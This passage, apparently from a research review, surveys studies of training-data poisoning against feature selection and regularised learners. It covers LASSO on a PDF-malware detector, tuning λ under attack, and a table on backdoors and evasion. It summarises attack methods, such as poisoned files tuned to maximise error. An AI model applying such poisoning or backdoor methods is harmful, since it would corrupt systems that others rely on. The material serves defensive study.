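An adversary who can tamper with the training data can influence which features the learner selects. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) tested this on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted occurrences of 114 keywords. It compared LASSO with ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights and so tends to keep many small weights, and with the elastic net, which combines the two penalties.

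The attacker added files to a training set of 300 and adjusted their keyword counts step by step to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. When less than 5 per cent of the training files were poisoned, LASSO's top-ranked features overlapped with its original choice hardly more than a random selection would. At 20 per cent, which took 75 files, its error rate had risen from 2 to 20 per cent. The error of the other two methods rose slightly less, and ridge regression was the most robust overall. Copying random files and reversing their labels did far less damage.

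Xiao and colleagues explain why a method with a reputation for robustness did so badly. Choosing few features protects a learner from random variation in its sample, because noise has fewer features to affect. But an adversary's examples are not random, and they all push in the same direction. Ridge regression spreads the weight over more features, which probably reduces the influence of any one example on the ranking.

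The attacker did about as well with a similar sample of files as with the real training set, but this doesn't hold for every problem. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that for some problems, LASSO's choice of features is secure against an adversary who can't see the training data and highly vulnerable to one who can. In these problems, a few poisoned examples can make LASSO select one particular feature it would otherwise leave out. An adversary has to see the data to work out which feature it is, and can otherwise only guess.

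### Stronger penalties on poisoned data

The strength of a penalty on large weights is usually written λ. Studies of poisoning often fix λ before the attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and Spencer (2020) argue in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that this ignores the learner's ability to choose λ again after the poison arrives. They modelled an attacker who takes this response into account. The chosen λ rose with the share of poisoned examples, and the penalty on squared weights made the learner more stable, contrary to earlier reports. Their 2021 paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, concludes that holding λ fixed understates how well learners withstand poisoning.

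*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) extends the work to deep networks and to the penalty that LASSO uses. Both this penalty and the one on squared weights substantially reduced the error that poisoning caused without harming performance, though the penalty on squared weights was usually more stable. These results partly counter the findings of Xiao and colleagues against LASSO's penalty, but the paper measures error, not which features the learner picks.

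These are the clearest results in favour of a stricter preference for small weights, but they have two limits. The learner chose λ using a small set of trusted examples. Without them, it would have to judge each λ on data that the adversary may have altered, and could easily choose one that helps the attack. So the benefit comes partly from the trusted examples. The attacks were also indiscriminate, meaning they aimed to make the model worse at everything. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* leaves targeted attacks to future work. A backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary performance, so it might not lead the learner to raise λ at all.

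### Which combinations have results

The most useful comparison is also missing. To test the trade-off that the bit-counting predicts, researchers would have to change one setting in one kind of network and measure the effect on both a backdoor and a planted shortcut. Mingard and colleagues' method of varying the starting weights would suit small networks, but they used it without an adversary. For unlearnable data, the nearest evidence comes from comparing deep networks with linear or two-layer ones, which differ in much more than how strongly they prefer simple hypotheses.

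In the table, "no test found" means that there may be a published test, but none has come to light.

| Attack | Sense of simplicity changed | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smoothness | Weaker | Better on regression, tables and arithmetic, almost no change on image classification (Teney and colleagues) |
| None, but the training data contain a shortcut | Smoothness | Weaker | Network uses the harder feature, given suitable held-out data and early stopping (Teney and colleagues) |
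| None, but the test pictures are new or corrupted | Coarse detail over fine detail | Stronger | Small gains on new CIFAR-10 pictures, mixed results on wildlife and corrupted pictures (Chang and colleagues) |
| Adversarial perturbation | Coarse detail over fine detail | Stronger | Mostly worse, by up to about 15 points under PGD (Chang and colleagues) |
| Evasion by changing a few features | Few features | Stronger | Easier to evade (Li and Vorobeychik; Demontis and colleagues) |
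| Indiscriminate poisoning | Few features | Stronger | Unstable choice of features and slightly higher error than with ridge regression (Xiao and colleagues) |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Small weights | Stronger, tuned on trusted data | Lower error (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues) |
| Backdoor | Capacity, by freezing features | Stronger, at least for a single neuron | Adversary needs a more conspicuous trigger (Seddik and Seddik) |
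| Backdoor | Penalty on complexity | Stronger | Less effective over a range of settings (Cinà and colleagues) |
| Backdoor | Smoothness, or few features | Either | No test found |
| Unlearnable data | Any, with only the strength changed | Either | No test found |
| Selection of genuine examples | Any | Either | No test found |
| Any | Description length | Either | No test found |
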